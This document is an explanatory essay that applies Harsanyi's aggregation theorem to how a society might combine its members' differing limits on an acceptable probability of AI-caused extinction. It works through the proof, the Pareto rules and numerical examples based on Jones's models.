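# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and society's acceptable probability of AI catastrophe

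## The decision and the limit each person would set

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics and moral philosophy about how a society should rank risky options when its members rank them differently. The economist John Harsanyi proved it in 1955. Suppose that each person ranks risky options by expected utility (a probability-weighted average, defined below), that society does the same, and that society prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then, roughly, society has to rank the options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

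Harsanyi's theorem bears on AI policy because people differ in how large a chance of AI catastrophe they would accept in return for AI's benefits, while a government has to choose one policy for all of them. "Catastrophe" here means that AI kills everyone. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults that month, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue (Blaze Media, *Poll*, 2026).

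### The gamble

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company deploy a very powerful AI. If it allows the deployment, everyone dies with probability p, and with probability 1 − p everyone goes on to a much better life. If it forbids the deployment, life continues roughly as it is.

In economics, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Deploying is a lottery over two outcomes, and forbidding is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. A person follows expected utility if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers. Utility in this sense summarizes how someone chooses under risk. Whether it also measures how well their life goes is a harder question, which this section does not need to answer.

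Three utilities describe the gamble for any one person: d if the catastrophe happens, s if the government does not deploy the AI, and a if it deploys the AI and things go well. The expected utility of deploying is (1 − p)a + pd. The person is indifferent between the two options when that equals s:

(1 − p)a + pd = s

Multiplying out gives a − p(a − d) = s, and so the probability at which the person is indifferent is

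p* = (a − s) / (a − d)

This is the personal limit, the highest probability of catastrophe at which that person would still choose to deploy. The numerator is what they gain if the AI goes well. The denominator, a − d, is the difference between their best and worst outcomes, which we call their stake.

If Ana has d = 0, s = 80 and a = 100, her limit is 20/100, or 20%. When the probability of catastrophe is 10%, deploying has an expected utility of 90, which is more than 80, so she is for it. At 30%, the expected utility is only 70, so she is against it. She stands to gain 20 and to lose 80, so she will accept odds of up to one to four on catastrophe. Ben has the same d and a but is happier with life as it is, so his s is 95 and his limit is 5%.

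The formula works only when s lies between d and a. Someone who expects AI to make life no better has a limit of zero, and someone who finds present life no better than death would accept any risk.

The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so adding 50 to all three of Ana's numbers, or multiplying them all by ten, changes neither her choices nor her limit. Jones (2023) analyzes this gamble in *The A.I. Dilemma* and sets the utility of death at zero. His cutoff for using the AI is one minus the ratio of utility without AI to utility with it, which is the formula above with d = 0.

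Ana's limit determines only where s sits between d and a, which is 80% of the way up. A person with utilities of 0, 800 and 1,000 has the same limit but a stake ten times as large. We can't tell from either person's choices between gambles whether that difference is real or just a different choice of unit.

The utility s must also account for the dangers of a world without the AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to the common comparison of AI development with Russian roulette. He compares it instead to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, because people who never get the AI will still die of age and disease, and other dangers to civilisation remain. The formula stays the same, with s as the average utility over everything that might happen without the AI.

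If refusing today leaves open the chance to deploy a safer system in ten years, s should include the value of that chance. Suppose it raises Ana's s from 80 to 90. Her limit for deploying now then falls from 20% to 10%, though her attitude to risk has not changed. Someone who asks for a person's limit therefore has to say whether the alternative is never deploying or possibly deploying later.

### Why limits differ

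In economists' models, much depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value to a person. The usual measure is relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), which is the percentage by which the value of one more dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. In symbols it is −c·u″(c)/u′(c), where u(c) is the utility of consuming c. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, no matter how high consumption already is. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and utility approaches a ceiling. However rich the AI makes people, *a* cannot rise past that ceiling.

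A small calculation gives a feel for the effect. Put death at zero, measure consumption in multiples of today's American average, and suppose, as Jones does, that the average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. The utility functions that fit are 6 + log c for γ = 1, 7 − 1/c for γ = 2, and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for γ = 3. If the AI multiplies consumption and changes nothing else, the average American's limits come out as follows. (The table is a bare illustration of the formula. Jones's own calibrated limits come from a fuller model with growth over time.)

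| Consumption if the AI goes well | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 times today's | 43.4% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

When γ is 2 or 3, going from ten times today's consumption to unlimited wealth barely changes the limit. When γ is 1, a person promised unlimited wealth would accept any risk short of certain death, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

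Income matters for the same reason. If γ is still 2 and the AI multiplies everyone's consumption by ten, someone who now consumes a quarter of the American average has a limit of about 55%, and someone who consumes four times the average has a limit of about 3%. Jones draws the same general conclusion, that poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

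I trust the direction of this result more than its size. With these numbers, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figure of $40,000, so the model implies that anyone below that line would be no worse off dead. Many people live on less than that and want to go on living. The function fits middle American incomes but fails for the people for whom it gives the highest limits.

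AI might also lengthen lives, which affects the limit far more than higher consumption does because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Bostrom's simplest model counts only years of life. People have on average 40 years left. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Deploying then raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which requires p to be below about 97%. In the terms used above, d = 0, s = 40 and a = 1,400.

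That 97% is the point at which expected years of life break even, and it is a person's limit only if they value a year in the distant future as much as next year. Most people probably don't. For someone who discounts the future at 3% a year, and whose yearly risk of death would fall from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400 if the AI goes well, the limit is 44%. The limit also depends on the size of the benefit. Without discounting, it is one third if the AI adds only 20 years to the 40 the person can expect now, and two thirds if those 60 years are also twice as good as present ones.

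Age affects the limit because older people usually have fewer years left to lose. If a successful AI would add 20 years to anyone's life, then by this calculation an 80-year-old who expects to live another eight years has a limit of 71%, and a 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 has a limit of 25%.

People also differ in how much risk they tolerate. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 account of his work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones remarks that the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. People also differ in what they have to lose besides their own lives. For a parent, or anyone who cares whether humanity continues, d may be well below the utility of their own death alone, which would lower the limit they set.

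### The limit and the estimate

Each person's limit is the probability of catastrophe they would accept, which doesn't tell us how likely the catastrophe is. Public discussion of AI risk often confuses the two. The term p(doom) refers to an estimate of the likelihood. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) define it as typically the probability of human extinction within this century. They separately ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth.

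Surveys mostly measure how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, not the highest probability they would accept. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a talk at Harvard a standard question about how likely AI is to one day wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% over the evening. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a version of the question in 2023, their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Neither group had to say what probability would be too high, so we can't tell from the rise at Harvard whether anyone's limit changed.

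Occasionally someone gives both an estimate of the risk and an indication of the limit they would set. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. This suggests that his limit is lower.

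The distinction changes how to read a poll. If Ana and Ben both think the risk is 10%, Ana votes to deploy and Ben votes against. If they both think it is 30%, they both vote against, though her limit is still four times his. So the 48% of Americans who want a pause may include risk-tolerant people who think catastrophe likely and cautious people who think it rather unlikely. A pollster who wants to learn about limits has to fix the probability in the question. The website *should we build asi* does this by asking visitors to vote on a hypothetical AI that experts are confident would bring utopia with probability 90% and extinction with probability 10%. A visitor who maximizes expected utility and votes yes has a limit of at least 10% for that particular utopia.

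People disagree widely about p. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk. Three mathematicians said 60–80%, others thought the risk low, and others thought that nobody knows enough to estimate it. Until the section on unknown probabilities, we assume that everyone shares one value of p, so any disagreement about deploying comes from a difference in limits.

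### From personal limits to a social limit

The social limit is the highest probability of catastrophe at which society's ranking still favours deploying. Getting there from personal limits takes five steps:

1. State the gamble: the outcomes, the alternative to deploying (never, or not yet), and the probability p that everyone shares.
2. Find each person's limit, (a − s)/(a − d).
3. Combine the limits. Because two people with the same limit can have very different stakes, this takes more than a list of percentages. Harsanyi's theorem supplies the form of the answer, a weighted sum of utilities, and leaves the weights open.
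4. Decide whose preferences count, and which ones. People not yet born might count or might not, and so might a living person's wishes about what happens to others.
5. Test the axioms, the assumptions from which Harsanyi derived the weighted sum. Anyone who rejects one of them needs another way to combine people's preferences, and may end up with a different limit.

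## Harsanyi's theorem and its proof

Ana's limit is 20% and Ben's is 5%. If one government has to act for both, a limit of 10% seems a reasonable compromise. A limit of 30% seems absurd, because at a 25% risk the government would deploy the AI over both their objections. Harsanyi's theorem extends this intuition about unanimity to every lottery a society might face and derives a formula for society's utility.

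### The theorem

The theorem starts with a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An outcome describes how things turn out for everybody, so the catastrophe is a single outcome in which Ana and Ben both die. Mixing two lotteries means running another lottery to choose between them. For example, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to deploy is a half-and-half mixture of deploying and not deploying.

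A person follows expected utility exactly when their ranking of lotteries satisfies four axioms. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, a short mathematical note, uses roughly this version:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
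- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the person's ranking, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the person prefers.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who satisfies such axioms has a utility function. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the function's numbers come from. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has 100. If a person finds an outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 60. Ana, whose limit is 20%, therefore has a utility of 80 for life without the AI.

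Harsanyi assumed that society's ranking also satisfies the axioms. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) defines society's preferences as those of a particular person judging what is good for society. A minister and a voter may therefore hold different social rankings, and the theorem applies to each separately. Harsanyi also let readers replace people's actual preferences with the ones those people would have if they knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly. This could matter a lot for AI, since most people have probably never worked out what risk they would accept.

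One more assumption, Pareto indifference, connects society's ranking to its members' rankings. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Weymark (1994), in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem with Alternative Pareto Principles*, points out that the 1955 theorem uses no other link between the rankings.

Write Uᵢ(L) for person i's expected utility from lottery L, and W(L) for society's. Under these assumptions there are weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant k such that, for every lottery L,

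W(L) = w₁U₁(L) + w₂U₂(L) + … + wₙUₙ(L) + k

A weighted sum plus a constant is called an affine function. The constant shifts the zero of society's scale without affecting any choice. The weights are the same for every lottery, so a government can't weight Ana heavily when it decides about AI and lightly when it decides about nuclear power.

The Pareto rule here is ex ante, because it concerns people's preferences before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out. Everyone also has to use the same probabilities.

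### The proof, with Ana and Ben

*Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) gives a proof short enough to follow with numbers. Suppose the government accepts at most a 10% probability of catastrophe, so that society's utilities are 0 for catastrophe, 90 for no deployment and 100 for success. A fourth possible outcome is a disappointing AI that takes many people's jobs and cures few diseases, leaving Ana slightly better off than she is now and Ben worse off.

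| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No deployment | 80 | 95 | 90 |
| AI goes well | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Disappointing AI | 82 | 88 | ? |

The proof begins by replacing each lottery with the list of everybody's expected utilities. Not deploying has the list (80, 95), with Ana's number first, and deploying at a 10% risk has the list (90, 90). A coin toss between the two has the list (85, 92.5), halfway between them, because expected utility is an average. So if society can reach two lists, it can also reach every list on the straight line between them. In other words, the set of reachable lists is convex. In this example the set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (80, 95) and (100, 100), and the disappointing AI lies inside it.

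Pareto indifference implies that society's utility W depends only on the list. If two lotteries have the same list, Ana and Ben are each indifferent between them, so society is too, and W is the same for both. We can therefore write W(L) = F(list of L) for some function F.

This determines the missing number. Consider a lottery with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 40% chance of no deployment and a 50% chance of success. Ana's expected utility from it is 32 + 50 = 82, and Ben's is 38 + 50 = 88. Both are indifferent between this lottery and the disappointing AI, so society must be too. Society's expected utility from the lottery is 36 + 50 = 86, so the question mark must be 86.

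Next, F must respect mixing. Take any two reachable lists x and y, and pick a lottery L with list x and a lottery M with list y. The mixture that gives L with probability λ and M otherwise has the list λx + (1 − λ)y. Society follows expected utility, so its utility for the mixture is λW(L) + (1 − λ)W(M). Hence

F(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y)

A function with this property is affine. Choose a list in the interior of the reachable set, measure all other lists as differences from it, and let G be the change in F from that point, so that G(0) = 0. Mixing x with the starting point gives G(tx) = tG(x) for any t between 0 and 1. Mixing x and y half and half gives G(½x + ½y) = ½G(x) + ½G(y), and doubling both sides gives G(x + y) = G(x) + G(y) for lists close enough to the starting point. A function that scales and adds like this is a weighted sum of the entries in the list. The starting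 point adds only the constant k.

With two people, the graph of F over the triangle is flat, so the heights of its three corners determine it. The catastrophe gives k = 0. Success gives 100w₁ + 100w₂ = 100, and no deployment gives 80w₁ + 95w₂ = 90, so w₁ = 1/3 for Ana and w₂ = 2/3 for Ben. For the disappointing AI, the formula gives 82/3 + 176/3 = 86, which agrees with the direct argument.

### Other proofs

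Hänni adapts a 1992 proof by the economist Peter Hammond, which shows that if society's utility function is not an affine function of the personal ones, some shift of probability between outcomes changes society's expected utility but no individual's. Suppose the government assigns the disappointing AI a utility of 96, and a lottery gives each outcome a 25% chance. Raising the chance of the disappointing AI to 35%, while lowering catastrophe to 24%, no deployment to 21% and success to 20%, leaves Ana's expected utility at 65.5 and Ben's at 70.75 but raises society's from 71.5 to 72.5. The government would then prefer the second lottery even though both citizens are indifferent between the two.

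Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with an example about fruit instead of algebra. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one prospect, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two prospects are therefore equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto rule, equally good overall. It follows that the value of pleasing both is the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. This is the clearest explanation I know of why overall value is a sum. However, it relies on outcomes in which one person does well while the other does badly, and human extinction is not such an outcome.

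Coulhon and Mongin write that Harsanyi's 1955 proof "lacked definiteness" and identify a mistake in the version he published in 1977. Several mathematicians and economists supplied new proofs between 1979 and 1986. One philosopher published a supposed counterexample, but the theorem holds. Later work proved it from weaker assumptions. Coulhon and Mongin do without a list of basic outcomes and require only that society can mix the options it chooses between. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, reduce the argument to a convex set of utility lists and a Pareto-like condition.

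### What each Pareto rule implies about the weights

The proof does not show that the weights are positive. Hänni gives the example of a society that ranks lotteries by minus the sum of everyone's utilities. This society is indifferent whenever everybody is indifferent, so it satisfies Pareto indifference, but it prefers lotteries that make people worse off overall. Harsanyi knew this, and in a footnote he suggested an additional postulate for anyone who wanted to exclude negative weights.

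Stronger Pareto rules exclude them. Pivato collects several of the results in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, and Weymark (1993) treats the weak rule in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle*.

| Pareto rule | Condition on society's ranking | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | If everyone is indifferent between L and M, so is society | Any sign |
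| Semi-strong | If everyone finds L at least as good as M, so does society | Zero or positive, possibly all zero |
| Weak | If everyone prefers L to M, so does society | Zero or positive, at least one positive |
| Strong | Semi-strong, and if in addition someone prefers L, so does society | All positive |

The weak rule gives this result only if everybody has the same strict preference over at least one pair of lotteries. If Ana and Ben had opposite preferences over every pair, the weak rule would allow any social ranking. The AI gamble meets the condition because everyone prefers success to catastrophe.

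That one point of agreement is enough to derive Pareto indifference from the weak rule. Suppose Ana and Ben are both indifferent between L and M. If we mix L with a 1% chance of success and M with a 1% chance of catastrophe, both people prefer the first mixture, so society does too. The same holds for any smaller chance, so by continuity society cannot prefer M to L. Swapping the roles of L and M shows that it cannot prefer L to M either, so it is indifferent.

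The government with a limit of 30% has a utility of 70 for no deployment, so the equations give Ana a weight of 5/3 and Ben a weight of −2/3. At a 25% risk, deploying has an expected utility of 75 for Ana, Ben and society. No deployment has a utility of 80 for Ana, 95 for Ben and 70 for society, so the negative weight leads society to deploy even though Ana and Ben both prefer no deployment.

Yet this government satisfies Pareto indifference on the three outcomes of the original gamble (catastrophe, no deployment and success). Ana and Ben are never both indifferent between two different lotteries over these outcomes, so the rule never applies. The weak rule requires both weights to be zero or positive, so society's utility for no deployment must lie between 80 and 95, and the social limit between 5% and 20%. At either end, society's preferences depend only on one person's, and the strong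 rule excludes both ends.

If a society only ever faced this one gamble, the theorem would add very little to common sense. It would imply only that society's limit must lie between the lowest and highest personal limits. The formula becomes informative when the same society also has to rank other lotteries, as the example of the disappointing AI shows.

### What happens without each axiom

Suppose there is one dose of a life-saving drug. Giving it to Ana has the list (100, 0), and giving it to Ben has the list (0, 100). Suppose also that society violates independence by ranking lotteries according to the sum of the square roots of the two expected utilities. This ranking satisfies every Pareto rule in the table. Each certain allocation scores 10, but a coin toss between them scores about 14, because its list is (50, 50). If society maximized expected utility, the coin toss would also score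 10. F still exists, but it no longer respects mixing, so it is not affine. The economist Peter Diamond based an objection to Harsanyi on this preference for the coin toss, which the section on fair chances examines.

In the AI gamble, the square-root society has a limit of about 12.7%. A society that gave Ana and Ben equal weights on their present scales would have a limit of 12.5%, so no one could detect the broken axiom from the limit alone.

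If a person violates independence, the proof fails at an earlier step, the claim that the list of a mixture is the mixture of the lists. Suppose Ana is indifferent between life without the AI and deployment at a 20% risk, and Ben does not care either way. Society is then indifferent too. Now suppose both options are preceded by a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first becomes a 50% chance of normal life, and the second becomes a 40% chance of success. If Ana valued the first option partly for its certainty, she may now prefer the second, since neither is certain any more. If she does, society must remain indifferent by its own independence axiom but side with Ana by the strong Pareto rule, so no social ranking can satisfy both.

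Without Pareto indifference, society can care about things that no member cares about. Suppose that AI could go well in two ways, with the world's cathedrals standing or without them, and that Ana and Ben are indifferent between the two. A government that adds 10 points for the cathedrals still follows expected utility, but it assigns different social utilities to two outcomes with the same list of individual utilities, so the function F does not exist. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote Harsanyi as saying that the Pareto rule excludes "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". The survival of humanity could be such a value. A government that cares about it beyond what its citizens want for themselves and for others falls outside Harsanyi's framework.

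The remaining axioms for society are completeness, transitivity and continuity, and without any one of them society's ranking may not fit on a single numerical scale. Continuity fails if the government always follows Ana's preferences and consults Ben's only when she is indifferent. This ranking satisfies the strong Pareto rule, but no pair of positive weights reproduces it, because any positive weight for Ben would let a large enough gain for him outweigh a tiny loss for her. Transitivity can fail under majority voting, which respects unanimity. When three voters rank the options in different orders, majorities may prefer L to M, M to N, and N to L.

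Completeness is perhaps the most tempting axiom to give up. A government could rank two lotteries only when its citizens agree, and otherwise take no position. With Ana and Ben, it would deploy below a 5% risk, refuse above 20%, and have no view in between. This is coherent, but it doesn't yield a social limit. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* reports that economists have extended the theorem to incomplete rankings by giving society a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

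### When choices reveal the weights

With Ana and Ben, a social limit of 10% was enough to show that their weights were 1/3 and 2/3. A third citizen undoes this. Carla has utilities of 0, 90 and 100, so her own limit is 10%. The government's choices about AI are now consistent with at least three descriptions:

| Description | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla decides alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
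| Carla counts for nothing | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Everyone counts | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In each row, the social utility of no deployment is 90, so the limit is 10%. The same is true for any weight for Ana from 0 to 1/3, provided that Ben's is twice hers and Carla has the rest. Someone who observed only the government's AI policy could not tell whether Carla was a dictator or had no influence.

Pivato's condition for uniqueness is that, for each person, there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everybody else is indifferent. The weights are then unique up to multiplying all of them by a common factor. A small rise in Ana's pension, at a cost nobody else notices, might be such a case, and society's attitude to it would then show what weight society gives to Ana. Mongin and Pivato express the same condition algebraically. It requires that nobody's utility function is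 a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, as Carla's is (a third of Ana's plus two thirds of Ben's). The weights also fail to be unique if two people have identical preferences, since only the total of their weights then matters.

Independence in this sense is demanding because the number of outcomes has to exceed the number of people. A gamble on extinction has three outcomes, so at most two people's utilities can be independent. A country of ten million would need more than ten million outcomes. To find out how much a government cares about each citizen, we have to look at its choices about taxes, hospitals and roads, which affect citizens differently.

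Even unique weights don't show how much each person matters, because the unit of each utility scale is arbitrary. If we multiply Ana's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, every social choice stays the same, so a weight of 1/30 on the new scale means what 1/3 meant on the old one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this freedom to choose scales on which all weights equal 1, which turns the weighted sum into a plain sum without changing any ranking. Harsanyi did much the same in the 1970s. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies choosing those scales over others. They prefer Harsanyi's 1955 view that each observer would weight individuals in their own way.

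The theorem concerns one fixed set of preferences, so it also doesn't constrain how the weights change when people change their minds. If Ana became happier with her present life and her limit fell from 20% to 10%, the government could reweight her and Ben from scratch and still satisfy every axiom. Coulhon and Mongin note that a requirement to treat everyone alike cannot be formulated in Harsanyi's setting, because it compares what society does under one set of preferences with what it does when people have swapped them.

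A second theorem concerns a rule that turns every possible set of personal utility functions into a social one. Its main extra assumption is that society's utility for an outcome depends only on the utilities people assign to it, whichever preferences those utilities come from. The weights are then the same for all sets of preferences, and if swapping two people's utility functions never changes the result, everyone has the same weight.

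Equal weights require utilities to be comparable across people, since a 90 from Ana now counts exactly like a 90 from Ben. Their choices between lotteries cannot establish that comparability, and the social limit depends on it. If Ana's utilities were multiplied by ten and Ben's left alone, equal weights would give the two of them a limit of about 18.6% instead of 12.5%.

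## Combining different personal limits into one

With equal weights, Ana and Ben had a joint limit of 12.5%. When we multiplied Ana's utilities by ten, it rose to about 18.6%. Putting Harsanyi's weighted sum into the gamble shows why. If the government deploys the AI at a probability of catastrophe p, person i has an expected utility of aᵢ − p(aᵢ − dᵢ). If it doesn't, person i has sᵢ. Society is indifferent when the two weighted sums are equal:

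Σ wᵢ[aᵢ − p(aᵢ − dᵢ)] = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here Σ means adding up over everybody, and the constant k has cancelled because it appears on both sides. Solving for p gives the social limit:

P* = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − dᵢ)

A person's gain from a successful AI, aᵢ − sᵢ, equals their stake times their personal limit. If we write Dᵢ for the stake and pᵢ* for the personal limit, the formula becomes

P* = Σ wᵢDᵢpᵢ* / Σ wᵢDᵢ

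So the social limit is an average of the personal limits, with each limit counted in proportion to the person's influence, which is their weight times their stake. At first Ana and Ben both had stakes of 100, so their influence was equal and society's limit was halfway between 20% and 5%. Multiplying Ana's utilities by ten raised her stake to 1,000 and her share of the total influence to ten elevenths.

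Influence, unlike a weight or a stake, does not depend on the units of anyone's utility scale. A government needs to decide how much the difference between catastrophe and success for Ana matters compared with the same difference for Ben, but it doesn't need to know Ana's weight and stake separately.

If even a successful AI would leave someone worse off, their gain is negative, so their limit has to enter the average as a negative number. For example, a person with d = 0, s = 80 and a = 60 has a limit of −33%. Rounding that up to zero would ignore part of their loss and make the social limit too high.

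The previous section showed that the Pareto rule requires only that Ana and Ben's social limit be between 5% and 20%. Any limit a government picks in that range implies how much influence each of them has, even if the government did not intend it. A limit of 7%, for example, implies that Ben has six and a half times as much influence as Ana.

In a large country, unanimity will rarely settle whether a risk is acceptable. Among millions of people, there is probably someone who would accept no risk and someone who would accept nearly any, so almost every probability falls between the lowest and highest limits.

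### Jones's limits

To see how much the weights matter, we need realistic personal limits. Jones calculated some in *The AI Dilemma* (2023 working paper; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). In his main model, society decides once whether to use the AI. If it does, the AI either kills everyone at once, with some probability, or permanently raises annual growth in consumption per person from the usual 2% to 10%.

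Jones's yearly utility functions are the ones we used earlier, which value a year of life today at six years' consumption. For γ above 1, their ceiling is ū = 6 + 1/(γ − 1). He adds up utility over a whole population with births and deaths. The same formula describes a single person who discounts the future by 1% a year and has a 1% chance of dying each year. If r is the sum of those two rates and g is the growth rate of consumption, lifetime utility is

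V = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

For γ = 2, the ceiling is 7. Without AI, V is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With AI, V is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. Death has a value of zero, so the limit is 16.7/341.7, or 4.9%.

Jones also considers an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, and an AI that halves the yearly death rate to 0.5%, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. His limits are:

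| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The limits in the first column are lower than the limits of 13.0% (γ = 2) and 7.6% (γ = 3) we calculated earlier for a sudden tenfold rise in consumption, because in Jones's model people also get richer without AI, and the extra growth from AI takes time to arrive.

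As in the earlier table, infinite consumption adds little value at γ = 2 or 3. Lower mortality matters more because it multiplies the value of the whole future. When γ is 2, cutting r from 2% to 1.5% raises the first term of V by a third. Jones also tried discounting the future less, which changes these limits considerably, but that result depends on how we count people not yet born.

### Three citizens

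Jones compares three possible planners, each with a different γ. Suppose instead that they are three citizens of one country, each with the same consumption today. At 10% growth their limits run from 1.9% to 35%, so at a 10% risk one of them wants the AI and two don't. We can use the formula to work out what society should do once we know how much influence each citizen has. The theorem doesn't determine that influence, so we consider three simple ways to put their utilities on a common scale before giving each citizen a weight of 1.

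We could make the difference between catastrophe and success count equally for all three people. The social limit is then the simple average of their personal limits. We could instead make present life, s − d, equally valuable for everyone. Or we could make a small increase in today's consumption equally valuable for everyone. Jones's formula already does this, because marginal utility at today's consumption is 1 for any γ.

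| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 13.9% | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Equal value of present life | 16.9% | 82.6% | 41.3% |
| Equal marginal value of consumption | 17.6% | 83.4% | 41.9% |
| One planner with the average γ | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |

These social limits are an illustration based on Jones's formula and do not appear in his paper. For 10% growth, the choice of scale changes the limit by less than four percentage points. All three results are far above 4.9%, the limit for a planner who has the citizens' average γ of about 2. They are higher because the limit falls steeply as γ rises from 1 to 2 and only slowly after that, so averaging the three values of γ gives a much lower limit than averaging the three limits.

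A referendum would also give 4.9%, since the middle citizen decides under majority rule. The two methods agree by coincidence, because that citizen has almost exactly the average γ. Unlike a vote, a weighted sum depends on how far apart people's limits are. The citizen with γ = 1.01 has a limit seven times as high as the middle citizen's, which raises the average limit a lot. Lowering the higher limit to 6% would not change the result of a vote.

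When AI also halves mortality, the lowest personal limit is 26.5%, so all three citizens would accept a risk of 25%. Their disagreement about consumption then matters much less, and a government facing a 25% risk would not need any weights.

### How one citizen comes to dominate

With infinite consumption, two of the three scales give a social limit of five in six, or about 83%, although one of society's three members would refuse any risk of extinction above 7.1% and another any risk above 2.6%.

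The reason is the ceiling on utility. A year of unlimited wealth is worth 6.5 when γ is 3, 7 when γ is 2 and 106 when γ is 1.01, compared with 6 for a year at today's consumption. Over a lifetime, the stakes of the three citizens are 325, 350 and 5,300, so if a dollar today counts equally for everyone, the most risk-tolerant of them has 89% of the influence. Even if that citizen lived among fourteen people with γ = 3, the social limit would still be 51%.

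As γ approaches 1, the ceiling rises without bound. At γ = 1.001 it is 1,006, and the social limit for the three citizens is about 98%. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling. If even one person among eight billion had γ = 1 and any positive weight, success would be infinitely good for society and the social limit would be 100%.

Harsanyi's theorem does not strictly apply to that last case. Someone who would accept any risk short of certain death for infinite wealth violates the continuity axiom, because no mixture of catastrophe and success is exactly as good to them as life without the AI. But the theorem does apply at γ = 1.01 or 1.001, where the results are nearly as extreme. Lowering γ from 1.01 to 1.001 raises the social limit from 83% to 98%, though the two values would be very hard to tell apart from people's choices between ordinary gambles about income.

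If citizens have equal stakes, none can have more than a third of the influence, but the stakes depend on the gamble. Harsanyi's weights have to be the same for every lottery, so weights that equalize stakes in the gamble on 10% growth leave them unequal in the gamble on infinite consumption. A society with those weights has a limit of 13.9% for the first gamble and 78% for the second. Weights that equalize the stakes for infinite consumption instead give limits of 4.9% for 10% growth and 34% for infinite consumption. No single set of weights produces both the 13.9% and the 34% in the table's first row. Someone who proposes equal stakes has to say which outcomes define them, and the choice can change the limit for 10% growth by a factor of almost three.

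Could the risk-tolerant citizen compensate the others? With ordinary economic risks, people who differ in risk aversion can all gain by trading. Schulhofer-Wohl's *Heterogeneous Risk Preferences and the Welfare Cost of Business Cycles* (2008) studies an economy in which more cautious people buy insurance against recessions from less cautious people. These trades reduce the cost of business cycles for everyone, and the least risk-averse people benefit from the cycles.

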